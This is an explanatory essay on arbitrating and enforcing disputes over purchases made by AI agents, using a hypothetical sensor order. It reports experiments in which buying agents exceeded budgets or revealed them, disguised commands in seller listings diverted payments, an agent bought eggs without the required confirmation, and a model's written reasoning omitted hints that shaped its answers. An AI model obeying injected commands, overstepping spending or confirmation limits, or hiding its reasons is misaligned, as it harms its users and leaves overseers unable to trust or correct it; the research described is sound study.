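# How disputes over transactions made by AI agents could be arbitrated and enforced

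## What disputes do AI agents create, and what is arbitration?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as ordering, paying or negotiating, without a person approving each step. People and companies now use these agents to buy and sell. Some of the deals go wrong, and someone then has to decide who bears the loss. Courts can do this under contract law that long predates these agents. Arbitration is another option, in which the parties agree to be bound by the decision of a private decision-maker they accept. Companies that trade across borders already settle many of their disputes this way.

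Suppose a US firm tells its AI purchasing agent to buy 500 waterproof sensors for at most $20,000. The agent finds a German seller that sells through its own AI agent, and orders 500 sensors at $38 each, or $19,000 in all. It accepts the seller's standard terms, which include a clause sending disputes to arbitration, but leaves the word "waterproof" out of the order. The firm installs the sensors somewhere wet, and they fail.

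Nobody lied or broke into anything, and the agent stayed $1,000 under its limit. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, calls purchases of this kind "authorized, delivered, and wrong". (Wagman founded a company, Integria AI, with a commercial interest in the subject.)

### Three disputes from one order

The firm will probably first ask the seller for a refund. Its case is weak on the bare facts, because the seller shipped what the order described, but it improves if the seller had reason to know what the sensors were for. The 1980 UN sales convention, which applies by default to sales between US and German businesses, generally requires goods to suit any particular purpose that the buyer made known to the seller, even by implication. So if the buyer's agent mentioned a harbour installation while negotiating the price, the messages between the two programs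 become the main evidence. The convention's drafters had no reason to consider whether a seller "knows" something that only its software received.

The firm can also claim against the provider, the company that supplied its purchasing agent, because the firm typed "waterproof" and the software dropped the word. This claim doesn't involve the German seller. It is governed by the provider's terms of service, which may well have a different dispute clause and a cap on what the provider owes.

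In Wagman's example, an agent booking a family holiday on a $5,000 budget buys nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. The loss could fall on the user who gave a vague instruction, the provider whose model misread it, the merchant whose agent extracted worse terms, or the platform or payment company in between. Ordinary contract law would leave the loss with the buyer unless the buyer could shift it to somebody else, so Wagman's claim that no rule decides among them today is a little too strong. But the law has no rule made for software that misreads an instruction.

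The seller may also bring the claim. Suppose the firm refuses to pay the $19,000 because, it says, it authorised only a purchase of waterproof sensors. The dispute is then about attribution, the legal rule that treats what an automated system does as the act of a particular person. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, described the same problem for card payments. In a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment under the card network's rules, the merchant bears the loss unless it can produce enough evidence that the customer properly authorised the payment. Nobody has settled how much evidence is enough when software started the payment. A mandate, a signed, machine-readable record of what the buyer authorised, would help settle this, but not always in the seller's favour. In the sensor case, it would show that the agent kept to the price limit, but perhaps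 also that the sensors didn't match the product description.

These claims are hard to pursue together. A buyer who demands compensation for bad sensors relies on a contract with the seller, but denying having authorised the order means denying that the contract exists. That denial also calls the arbitration clause into question, since the same software accepted it in the same order. The seller's clause does not bind the provider, so a buyer who loses to the seller and then pursues the provider may have to start again before a different decision-maker, who could interpret the same log differently.

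The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a US not-for-profit body that administers arbitrations for a fee, offers a simpler scheme. *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*, which the AAA published in April 2026, summarises a paper by its president, Bridget McCormack, and David Fischer of the company Integra Ledger. The paper reduces such disputes to four questions: who is behind an action, for whom they are acting, what the terms were, and what authority the agent had. These questions suit disputes between buyer and seller well, but they fit claims against the provider much less well, because everyone may agree on who the parties are and what the instruction was, and disagree about how badly the software carried it out.

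### Why the software is not a party

Nobody in the sensor case can sue the purchasing agent itself. A party to a contract or lawsuit needs legal personhood, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties, own property, and sue and be sued in one's own name. Present law gives that capacity to human beings, companies and some other bodies, but not to programs. In law, an agent is a person who acts for another person, called the principal. An AI agent has a principal in the everyday sense, the person or organisation it acts for, but in most legal systems it is not a legal agent.

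Air Canada made the opposite argument, that its chatbot was legally distinct from the company and responsible for itself. According to *Agentic commerce*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the chatbot had told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket, although the airline's terms did not allow retroactive refunds. The Canadian tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline liable. The commentary compares this with a Singapore case about trades between computer programs on a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange's operator, Quoine, argued that the software's knowledge should count as its user's knowledge, but the court looked at what the human programmer had known.

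Neither case closely resembles the sensor dispute, because the chatbot misquoted a policy and bought nothing, and the Singapore programs followed fixed rules. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in October 2025 that courts had yet to apply the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems. But a court can resolve the sensor dispute without deciding whether an AI agent can be a legal person. According to Mondaq's *Contracting by agent*, the narrower problem in contract formation is which terms the principal, here the firm, was agreeing to, how it accepted them, and when.

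The software also has no money of its own to pay an award, which is a practical reason to look past it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, adds that agents' identities are transient and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to them. It calls for an identifiable person or organisation to answer for each agent.

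### How arbitration works

Arbitration requires an agreement, usually a clause in the main contract. *Blockchain & Web3 Disputes*, from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), includes the AAA's model clause for US commercial contracts. The clause sends any controversy arising out of the contract to arbitration under the AAA's rules and allows any court with jurisdiction to enter judgment on the result. An international clause normally also names a seat, the place whose law governs the arbitration and whose courts supervise it. To begin a case, the claimant files a demand with a summary of the claim, a copy of the clause and a fee. The AAA generally handles cases between businesses under its commercial rules and cases between a business and a consumer under separate consumer rules.

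The next step is to appoint the arbitrator. A single arbitrator would normally hear a claim the size of the sensor buyer's. In large cases, each side often names one arbitrator, and those two or the institution choose a third to preside. If the parties cannot agree on an arbitrator, the institution appoints one. Arbitrators have to disclose their ties to the parties, and either side can challenge one who looks biased.

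The parties then submit written statements of case, documents, witness evidence, and expert evidence if the matter needs it. The arbitrator may hold a hearing or decide from the written material alone. In the sensor case, the evidence would include the firm's instruction, the order, the messages between the two agents, the version of the terms that the buyer's agent accepted, and perhaps an engineer's report on why the sensors failed.

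The arbitrator's final decision is called the award. In most countries the losing side cannot appeal the award for errors of fact or law. It can ask the courts of the seat to set the award aside, but only for a few reasons, such as that there was no valid agreement to arbitrate or that it had no fair chance to present its case.

An arbitrator cannot force the loser to pay, so a winner who is not paid has to ask a court in a country where the loser has assets to enforce the award. Under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty with more than 170 member states, including the United States and Germany, courts must enforce the award unless one of a few grounds for refusal applies.

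In litigation, by contrast, a court with jurisdiction can hear a case whether or not the defendant agrees, the state supplies the judge, the proceedings are mostly public, and the loser can usually appeal. A mediator helps the parties negotiate but cannot impose an outcome, so the German seller can refuse to settle if it thinks it has done nothing wrong. A platform's complaints desk decides complaints, often quickly and free of charge, but it applies the platform's own policy, and its decisions do not have the legal standing of an arbitration award. It also has a conflict of interest when the complaint is about the platform's own AI agent, because the platform is then the defendant.

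Traders in different countries choose arbitration largely because neither wants to litigate in the other's courts. The US firm would rather not argue its case in Germany, and the German seller probably doesn't want to face an American jury. In arbitration, they can pick a neutral seat, a language and an arbitrator who knows something about sensors. They can also expect courts abroad to enforce the award, because the New York Convention covers far more countries than any treaty on court judgments. But the parties have to pay the arbitrator, and in a $19,000 dispute the fees could use up much of the amount at stake.

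### The proposal

The proposal is to build arbitration into the deals that AI agents make. The agents would agree to a dispute clause along with the price, a private institution would hear any dispute, and courts, or perhaps the payment systems themselves, would enforce the award. Supporters cite the law merchant, the commercial rules and courts of medieval European traders, as a precedent, though historians disagree about how private it was. The question is whether such institutions could settle disputes between a user and the provider of the user's agent, as well as disputes between parties whose agents dealt with each other.

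The AAA entered this field in 2026 and now lists "Agentic Commerce and Autonomous Transactions" among the types of dispute it handles. On 24 June, with Integra Ledger and a coalition of other companies, it launched the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard that helps agents find and verify the legal terms of a deal. *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (Cejvan, 2026) is a repost of the announcement for Trinsic, one of the contributing companies. The listing doesn't show that the AAA has received any such cases, and the AAA has a financial interest in promoting the category because it earns fees from the cases it attracts.

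The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises a paper by McCormack and the law professor David Hoffman. They expect that unless the industry builds its own legal infrastructure, courts and regulators will decide these disputes using doctrines not designed for autonomous agents, with costly, fragmented and unpredictable results. The Air Canada case is some evidence against this, since a small-claims tribunal rejected a novel defence using ordinary law. Even if McCormack and Hoffman are right about the courts, that is a reason to write rules and keep good records early, and having private arbitrators decide the cases would need a separate justification.

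### How much agents buy at present

AI agents still make only a small share of purchases. They made fewer than 1% of US purchases over the Black Friday and Cyber Monday weekend of 2026, according to an Accenture executive quoted in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The payments company Adyen put the share at under 0.5% of what it processed. Stripe, another payments company, recorded $20 million in agent orders over those days, according to a New York Times report cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). That would be about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe had processed over the same period a year earlier. Larger-sounding figures usually measure something other than purchases. For example, the 91% rise in AI traffic to retail sites reported in Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion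 Online* (2026) counts visits.

Growth from this tiny base has been very fast. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention company's network of merchants, puts agent orders that week at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. Meta's Muse, an agent released only in September, placed 53% of the orders in the last full week of November.

Forter also reports that about 72% of agent orders were for $200 or less and only 4% were for more than $1,000, so the typical dispute would be far too small to cover a traditional arbitrator's fee. In late November, 80% of agent orders went through the store's ordinary web pages, with the software filling in the forms as a shopper would, up from 15% in early September. The rest went through protocols built for agents. When an agent uses the ordinary checkout, the seller may have no evidence of what the customer authorised, or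 even that software placed the order.

Many buyers still keep some control over purchases. Accenture surveyed 25,590 consumers in 16 countries in January 2026, and only 9% were open to fully autonomous shopping, although 74% said they would trust a personal AI agent over their best friend to buy something for them. Similarly, Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task, but 23% trust it to handle the transaction. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November, still requires the user to approve each payment.

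Businesses are cautious too. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that companies mostly kept their outward-facing agents to narrow jobs, such as processing documents and answering customers' questions from a handbook. Systems of agents built to coordinate with one another were rare. A sensor deal with an agent on each side is therefore ahead of common practice. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2028 AI agents will intermediate 90% of purchases between businesses, worth more than $15 trillion. "Intermediate" could cover software that only draws up a shortlist for a human buyer.

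## What can a user claim when their own agent gets it wrong?

Most evidence on how often buying agents make mistakes comes from experiments. Error rates vary widely with the model and the task, and some errors that cost users money don't break any explicit limit. The software has no legal duties to its user, so a user who wants compensation has to claim against the provider, usually under terms the provider wrote.

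### How often agents depart from their instructions

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, made nine language models bargain with one another over real electronic devices, vehicles and property. The buying agent had instructions to get the lowest price, reject any deal above its budget, and keep the budget private unless it had to reveal it. The selling agent knew the estimated wholesale cost and had instructions not to sell below it. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, over 50 products and five budget levels.

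The buying agents exceeded their budgets in between 0.36% of cases (GPT-4o-mini) and 11.76% (Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model). OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which were among the best bargainers, did so in 2% to 3%. But every breach came at a budget below the list price, and two of the five budgets were at or below the seller's own cost, where the agent should normally have walked away. The study therefore mostly measures whether agents can refuse a deal, which is a harder test than an ordinary purchase. Gilbert + Tobin describe what looks like the same study and say that agents overspent 10% of the time, but only the weakest model overspent that often.

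When the budget was 20% above the list price, no agent went over budget, but several wasted the user's money by paying more than the list price. Often in these cases, the seller had asked early how much the buyer could spend, the buyer's agent had answered, and the seller had then quoted a price close to that figure.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. It scores each purchase as U = V × F − P, where V is the value to the customer of having the need met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The firm in the sensor case would get F = 0 and a score of minus $19,000, since sensors that let in water are no use to it.

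The customers' agents had instructions to find the cheapest business that met all the requirements, but they took the first offer that arrived 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. When searches returned 100 results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44% with GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning), but by only 4% with GPT-4o. The researchers also planted fake awards and disguised commands in some sellers' descriptions. The commands often diverted every payment from GPT-4o and two smaller open models, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

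In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each, and agents then traded the employees' real belongings without asking anyone for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which it randomly assigned each person either the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as seller and paid $2.45 less as buyer than Haiku did, in a market where the median price was $12. The participants didn't notice, and rated the fairness of deals made by the two models at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Anthropic sells both models and has an interest in showing that the more expensive one is worth the money, but it gains nothing obvious from reporting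 that customers couldn't tell them apart.

Much stronger models have since replaced most of the ones in these experiments, so the percentages are a poor guide to current error rates. Better models probably break fewer explicit limits, but it is less clear that they have stopped making purchases that follow the user's instructions and still leave the user worse off.

### What a human agent would owe

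Suppose the sensor firm had sent a human buyer instead. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) sets out the duties she would owe the firm under US law. She would have to put the firm's interests ahead of her own (the duty of loyalty), stay within the authority it gave her, and act with the care and competence normal for someone in her line of work.

The firm could sue her for breaking any of these duties. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who is allowed to spend $100 on a courier but spends $150, and so owes the principal the extra $50. An agent who finds goods for $9,000, bills the principal $10,000 and keeps the difference breaches the duty of loyalty, even if the principal was willing to pay $10,000.

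But a human agent isn't liable for every disappointing choice. Her authority includes whatever she reasonably believes the principal wants. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant who is told only that a document is urgent and must reach another city by nine the next morning. If he picks a $150 courier over a $75 one, the law would probably protect him because nobody mentioned a price. The sensor buyer has no such defence if the firm told her the sensors had to be waterproof and she left that requirement out. If the firm said only that the sensors were for a harbour, she may still have been careless, since a competent buyer would have asked.

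None of these duties binds an AI agent. Desai and Riedl point out that a legal agency relationship requires both sides to consent, which a program cannot do.

### Claims against the provider

The firm pays the provider for a service, so its obvious claim is for breach of contract, and it needs to show that the provider broke a promise. A large customer might have negotiated a promise that the agent will carry every specification into the order, which would make the sensor case easy. Standard terms are much less likely to contain such a promise. Desai and Riedl expect the terms for AI agents to follow those for other software, which disclaim perfect operation. Where no disclaimer applies, many legal systems imply a duty to perform a service with reasonable care, which should include copying a word correctly from an instruction into an order. If the provider built the agent on another company's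 model, the firm's contract is still only with the provider, even if that model caused the error.

Consumer law mostly won't help the firm, which was buying for its business, but it may help the family whose agent booked flights for the wrong weekend. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to perform services for consumers with reasonable care and skill, and a business cannot contract out of that duty. EU law lets consumers escape standard terms that are seriously unbalanced against them. In the United States, state laws against deceptive practices help mainly when the provider advertised something its agent could not do. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney went further at a banking conference in November, saying that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds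 its instructions. Courts don't have to follow that opinion.

To claim negligence, the firm would argue that the provider built or tested the agent carelessly. Many US states bar such claims between parties to a contract when the loss is purely financial, and sensors that don't work cause only financial loss. If the sensors short-circuited and set fire to other equipment, the firm would have a better case, possibly including a product liability claim. The tribunal in the Air Canada case awarded compensation for a negligent statement that caused only financial loss, but there the airline had misinformed its own customer about its own fares.

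The firm would also have to show that the provider was careless. One mistake wouldn't be enough to prove this, because even a well-built agent makes some. Comparative error rates would help. A provider is much easier to call careless if its model fails 12% of the time when others fail less than 1% of the time on the same test. The published evidence comes from experiments with older models, so a court would have to rely on those or order the provider to disclose its own tests.

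The most ambitious claim is that the provider owes the user a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty of loyalty like a human agent's. There is a decent argument for this, since the user hands over payment details and considerable discretion, and cannot realistically watch each decision. Desai and Riedl give the example of an agent told to buy a record player for under $450. Because the provider has a deal with one seller, the agent pays that seller $350 when another offers the identical model for $300. The user gets a record player within budget and may never learn about the cheaper one.

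Current practice doesn't fit such a duty well. Desai and Riedl point to OpenAI's February 2025 rules for its models, which put the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. They argue that if a shop deploys an assistant under those rules and tells it to promote the shop's own products, the assistant is legally working for the shop. That seems right when customers can see that the assistant belongs to the shop, but it is harder to defend when a service is sold to users as an agent that buys on their behalf.

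A fiduciary duty would mainly affect the remedy. A human agent who takes a secret commission usually has to hand it over even if the principal cannot prove a loss, and the same rule for providers would cover the record player case. Dropping a word is careless but not disloyal, so the rule would do little for the sensor firm unless the German seller had paid a commission for the order.

### What the provider's terms leave

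Even a good claim may be worth very little, because the provider's terms may limit damages. The terms also differ on where a dispute is heard. In its US consumer terms of December 2024, OpenAI capped its liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever was greater, required arbitration unless the user opted out within 30 days, and told users to check the model's output before relying on it. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms set the cap at $100 or six months' fees and sent disputes to the courts in San Francisco. Amazon's US terms excluded all damages as far as the law allowed. Amazon also used to require arbitration, but dropped the requirement in 2021 after lawyers filed about 75,000 individual demands, because it had to pay fees on each one. Companies often revise such terms.

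Business contracts commonly cap liability at a year's fees. If the sensor firm pays $200 a month for its agent, it can recover at most $2,400 of the $19,000 it spent. Such contracts also tend to exclude indirect losses, which could include income lost while the installation is out of action. An arbitrator would normally apply the same cap as a court.

Courts in many places won't enforce a liability cap in cases of gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, and consumer law may invalidate it. A customer with enough bargaining power can negotiate a higher one. The instruction to check the output also looks weak as a defence when an agent places orders without approval, because the user has no chance to check them first. The instruction makes sense for a draft email, which the user reads before sending.

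### Proving what went wrong

Suppose the firm says it typed "waterproof" and the provider denies it. The seller's record of the order and the bank's record of the payment would be the same whether the firm forgot the word or the agent dropped it. PYMNTS says that banks may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

The provider's log can settle that question if it is intact and includes the original instruction. But the provider, which is the defendant, controls the log. It may also have added its own instructions. Desai and Riedl explain that the software usually joins the user's request to a hidden "system prompt" before sending both to the model. The firm needs to see both texts, since an instruction to prefer certain sellers or keep orders short could explain the missing word.

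A complete log won't settle every case. Suppose the firm typed "sensors for the harbour job, under $20,000", and the log shows that the agent ordered sensors within that budget, but they weren't waterproof. The firm says any sensible buyer would have understood "harbour" to mean waterproof, and the provider says the instruction was unclear. If the agent were human, the arbitrator would consider what she reasonably believed the instruction meant. With software, the arbitrator has no belief to examine, but can ask how a competent human buyer would have read the same words.

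An arbitrator should give a model's own explanation of its action less weight than the log. Desai and Riedl favour explanations of this kind because they help users to challenge a decision, but they also warn that an explanation may not match the process that produced the action. Rerunning the same instruction many times would be more informative than asking the model. If the model dropped the word in 30 runs out of 100, the firm would have good evidence of a defect. The parties would need the same version of the model, though, and the provider may have withdrawn it by then.

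Poor bargains are even harder to prove. When an agent accepts the first offer under budget, the record shows a successful purchase but not the better offers the agent never asked for. Anthropic could measure what a weaker model cost its users only because it ran the same market four times. Eleven of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one mixed run and the stronger model in the other preferred the weaker model's results. An ordinary user sees only one run, and will rarely have a reason to complain or the evidence to win a dispute.

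### Can software design do better than legal duties?

Desai and Riedl think engineering can often prevent problems with AI agents. They propose using agency law as a list of the things that go wrong when one person acts for another, and then looking for engineering that prevents them. They don't want courts to treat software as a legal agent.

Desai and Riedl's main example is the API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. An agent can't complete a purchase unless the seller's system accepts the order and the bank's system approves the payment. They imagine a historian, Marla, who asks her agent to find works on an obscure theory and forgets to set a price limit. The agent finds a rare book priced at $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have kept raising their prices in response to each other, as happened on Amazon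 in 2011. It tries to buy the book, and Marla's card company declines the payment. A human agent might have signed a contract for the book, leaving Marla to dispute afterwards whether he had the authority to sign it.

This argument is very strong for limits that a computer can check. The buying agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment could break their budgets because the budget was only a sentence in their instructions. A payment card with the same limit would have declined every over-budget purchase, whichever model was bargaining. Blocking the purchase is better and much cheaper than giving the user a right to sue for the excess.

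But Marla's credit limit saved her, and her bank had set it for its own reasons. A copy at $4,000 might well have gone through, and she might have been almost as upset. The sensor order would also pass, because it was under budget, the seller was genuine, the firm could pay, and no system in the chain could detect that the sensors had to be waterproof. The seller could sensibly add a compulsory field for water resistance to its order format for sensors, but this works only for requirements that somebody thought of in advance.

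Desai and Riedl's second proposal is more relevant to the sensor problem. They suggest that the agent should explain what it is about to do, and why, before it does anything irreversible. The firm could then correct a misunderstanding before paying. But if the message read "500 sensors at $38 each", a busy person would have to notice that a word was missing. The gap would be much easier to see in a list that put each of the firm's original requirements next to the matching line of the product's specification.

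Confirmation can also fail. OpenAI's Operator agent was supposed to ask before any significant action, but Desai and Riedl recount how it bought a Washington Post reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery and fees, without asking. An agent that asks about everything, though, saves the user little work. Desai and Riedl accept this and leave the question of when an agent should ask to further research.

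They also argue that market pressure gives providers every reason to reduce errors, because sellers and banks will refuse to deal with a provider whose agents cause too many returns and chargebacks. This is plausible for errors that users notice. But the users in Anthropic's experiment didn't notice that they were paying more, and people don't return goods or dispute payments over a loss they don't know about. A provider that earns commission from the more expensive seller has a reason not to fix such errors.

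Desai and Riedl recognise the problem of divided loyalty. They say that current training, which aims to make models helpful, honest and harmless, doesn't address it, and they want developers to train for loyalty too. They also say that the companies behind AI agents should be responsible for their products. So their case is mainly against imposing a human agent's duties on software, and it leaves room for legal duties on the company that designs it. A company, unlike a program, responds to the prospect of paying damages. A cap of $100 or a year's fees removes most of that prospect, and so much of the legal pressure to build the safeguards Desai and Riedl recommend.

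## Can an AI agent commit its principal to arbitration?

A user normally accepts the provider's terms in person, by clicking a button when opening an account, so an arbitration clause in those terms raises no new question of consent. The seller's clause raises a harder question, because the sensor firm's agent accepted it along with the price and nobody at the firm read it. In the United States the clause probably still binds the firm, because the firm chose to buy through software. If the buyer were a consumer in Germany, the clause almost certainly wouldn't bind her.

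### Whose act was the order?

Every US state except New York, which has its own statute, has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs did or reviewed the resulting terms. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without human review, which fits a modern AI agent as well as the ordering systems of the 1990s. A federal act of 2000 contains a similar rule, but only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

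So the firm can't avoid the contract just because no employee saw it. But section 14 has no rule for software that misreads its instructions, and it leaves the contract's terms to ordinary contract law.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) went further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national statutes that it adopted in 2024 and published with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing what their systems do. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who "uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the sensor case, these factors favour attribution to the firm, which gave the instruction and wanted the goods, although the provider controlled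 more of how the software worked. Attribution does not affect the firm's claim against the provider.

Under Article 8, an optional exception, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. According to the guide, a party could use the article against a particular term as well as against the whole contract, so in principle the firm could challenge the arbitration clause alone.

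It would probably fail. Arbitration clauses are common in cross-border sales, so the firm should have expected one, and the German seller had no reason to think it hadn't. A clause that required three arbitrators on another continent, at a cost above the price of the sensors, would be easier to challenge. The missing word is a closer case. The firm can plausibly say it did not expect its agent to drop a stated requirement, but the seller couldn't have known about the requirement unless the firm's agent mentioned the harbour.

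A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it, and it is unclear whether any state has enacted this one. In May 2026, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) still expected legislation to take time because lawmakers had more urgent priorities (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*). Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a template meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one, but that template isn't binding either.

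### Did the agent have authority to accept the clause?

Courts could also draw on agency law. It applies to software only by analogy, but it distinguishes three ways someone else's signature can bind a principal.

Actual authority depends on what the principal told the agent or led it to believe. The law firm FBT Gibbons points out that a user may separately authorise an agent to browse, negotiate, spend, accept terms, or substitute one product for another. The sensor firm authorised spending and said nothing about dispute clauses. A US court would normally find that a human buyer in this position had implied authority to accept a seller's usual terms, since she could hardly buy anything otherwise. Some countries are stricter. Under article 1989 of the French Civil Code, for example, a power to settle a dispute does not include a power to submit it to arbitration.

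The agent's authority to place the order itself is more doubtful, because the firm authorised a purchase of waterproof sensors and the agent ordered sensors without specifying a kind. The seller would then rely on apparent authority, which depends on what the principal did to make the seller believe that the agent could act. The firm gave its agent an account and a means of payment, and it may have paid for earlier orders without complaint. An instruction that the seller never saw would not defeat that belief.

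An agent cannot create apparent authority by claiming to have authority. A seller that accepts a first order from unknown software, with nothing from the buyer to support it, therefore risks finding that the buyer is not bound. A mandate signed by the buyer would reduce this risk if the order matched it, and could also state whether the agent may agree to arbitration.

A principal ratifies an unauthorised transaction by accepting it afterwards. The firm took delivery and installed the sensors, which looks like acceptance, but ratification normally requires knowledge of the material facts. If a manager read an order confirmation that described ordinary sensors, the firm would struggle to deny ratification. If the confirmation went only to the agent, installing the sensors is much weaker evidence that the firm ratified the purchase.

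A principal also can't ratify only part of a transaction. If it claims compensation under the contract, a US court would usually hold it to the arbitration clause as well. Most buyers with a contractual complaint will therefore have to arbitrate, however weak the agent's original authority was. Authority matters more when the buyer refuses to pay or brings a claim that doesn't depend on the contract.

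### Whose knowledge counts?

The seller's liability may depend on whether it knew what the sensors were for, and perhaps no human at the seller knew. The leading case on what a party knows when its software trades is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020.

B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine stopped the exchange's program from supplying prices, leaving almost no orders in the market between ether and bitcoin. B2C2's program fell back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, around 250 times the going rate. The exchange's software bought ether at that price on behalf of customers whose positions it was closing automatically. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

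Quoine argued that the customers had contracted by mistake and that B2C2 knew it. Because the trades were made by programs, which have no knowledge or beliefs, the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the fallback price to protect B2C2 when market data was thin, not to exploit somebody's error, so B2C2 won. Jonathan Mance, a British judge sitting in the case, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that there had been a serious error.

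Suppose the buyer's agent wrote that the sensors were for a harbour, and only the seller's agent received the message. The majority's approach favours the seller because no programmer there knew about the harbour, but Mance's favours the buyer because a reasonable seller who had read the message would have asked about water.

Mance's question suits AI agents better. B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same output, and the programmer's plan explained the trade. Nobody at the sensor seller planned how its agent would respond to the word "harbour". But the company chose to have software read its customers' messages, and that choice shouldn't let it avoid knowing what they say. US courts already generally treat what a human employee learns on the job as known to the employer. UNCITRAL considered a rule that would determine a party's state of mind from its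 system's design and the circumstances in which the system went into operation, but left the matter to judges.

### What did the two agents agree to?

A principal that is bound by the contract may still dispute what it means. Suppose the agents agree to "arbitration under the Chamber's rules". The buyer says this means the International Chamber of Commerce in Paris, and the seller says it means the chamber of commerce in its own city. If people had negotiated the contract, each side could question the person who wrote the phrase.

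Hoffman, the law professor who wrote with the AAA's president about disputes of this kind, doubts in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* that questioning the software would help. He argues that companies are well on the way to providing a record of what an agent was told, was allowed to do and committed to, but that a trustworthy account of why it did so may not exist. He cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers planted hints that changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers. The model's written reasoning mentioned those hints only about a quarter of the time.

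Some scholars reply that a contract has never depended on what the parties were thinking. Under the objective theory of contract, a court enforces what a party's words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man who said he had only been joking still had to sell his farm. Hoffman accepts much of this, but he thinks the theory works better for deciding whether a party has a contract than for deciding what an ambiguous contract requires. His example is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an 1864 English case about cotton due to arrive on a ship called *Peerless*, when two ships of that name were making the same voyage. Courts usually resolve such ambiguities by looking at trade custom or the parties' past dealings, but two agents that close a single deal may have no past dealings.

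This worry is serious for prices, specifications and delivery, but less so for arbitration clauses, because arbitral institutions publish model clauses and an agent has no good reason to write its own.

Hoffman also drafts a term that would make the signed order conclusive and bar a tribunal from using either agent's prompts or reasoning to interpret it. Exceptions include fraud and disputes about whether an agent exceeded its authority. In the sensor case, the firm could use its original instruction to argue that it had not authorised the order, but not to argue that "sensors" meant waterproof ones. That is fair to a seller who never saw the instruction, although an arbitrator may find it hard to consider the instruction for one purpose and ignore it for the other.

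### What makes online terms binding

Most agents still buy through ordinary web pages, so the law on human shoppers matters. US courts generally require a reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and an act that clearly shows agreement. The law firm Proskauer describes a range of designs, from "clickwrap", where the user ticks a box or presses "I agree", to "browsewrap", where the site links to the terms somewhere and the company treats using the site as acceptance. Most of the litigation involves designs between these two, where the page has a notice that pressing "Purchase" or "Continue" also accepts the linked terms.

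Whether courts enforce an online arbitration clause can depend on small details of the sign-up page. In 2025 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a customer of the fitness company ClassPass to such a clause, partly because a page said that "signing up" meant agreement but its button was labeled "Continue". That year, the Fourth Circuit sent subscribers of the streaming service CuriosityStream to arbitration because it found the sign-up page clear enough.

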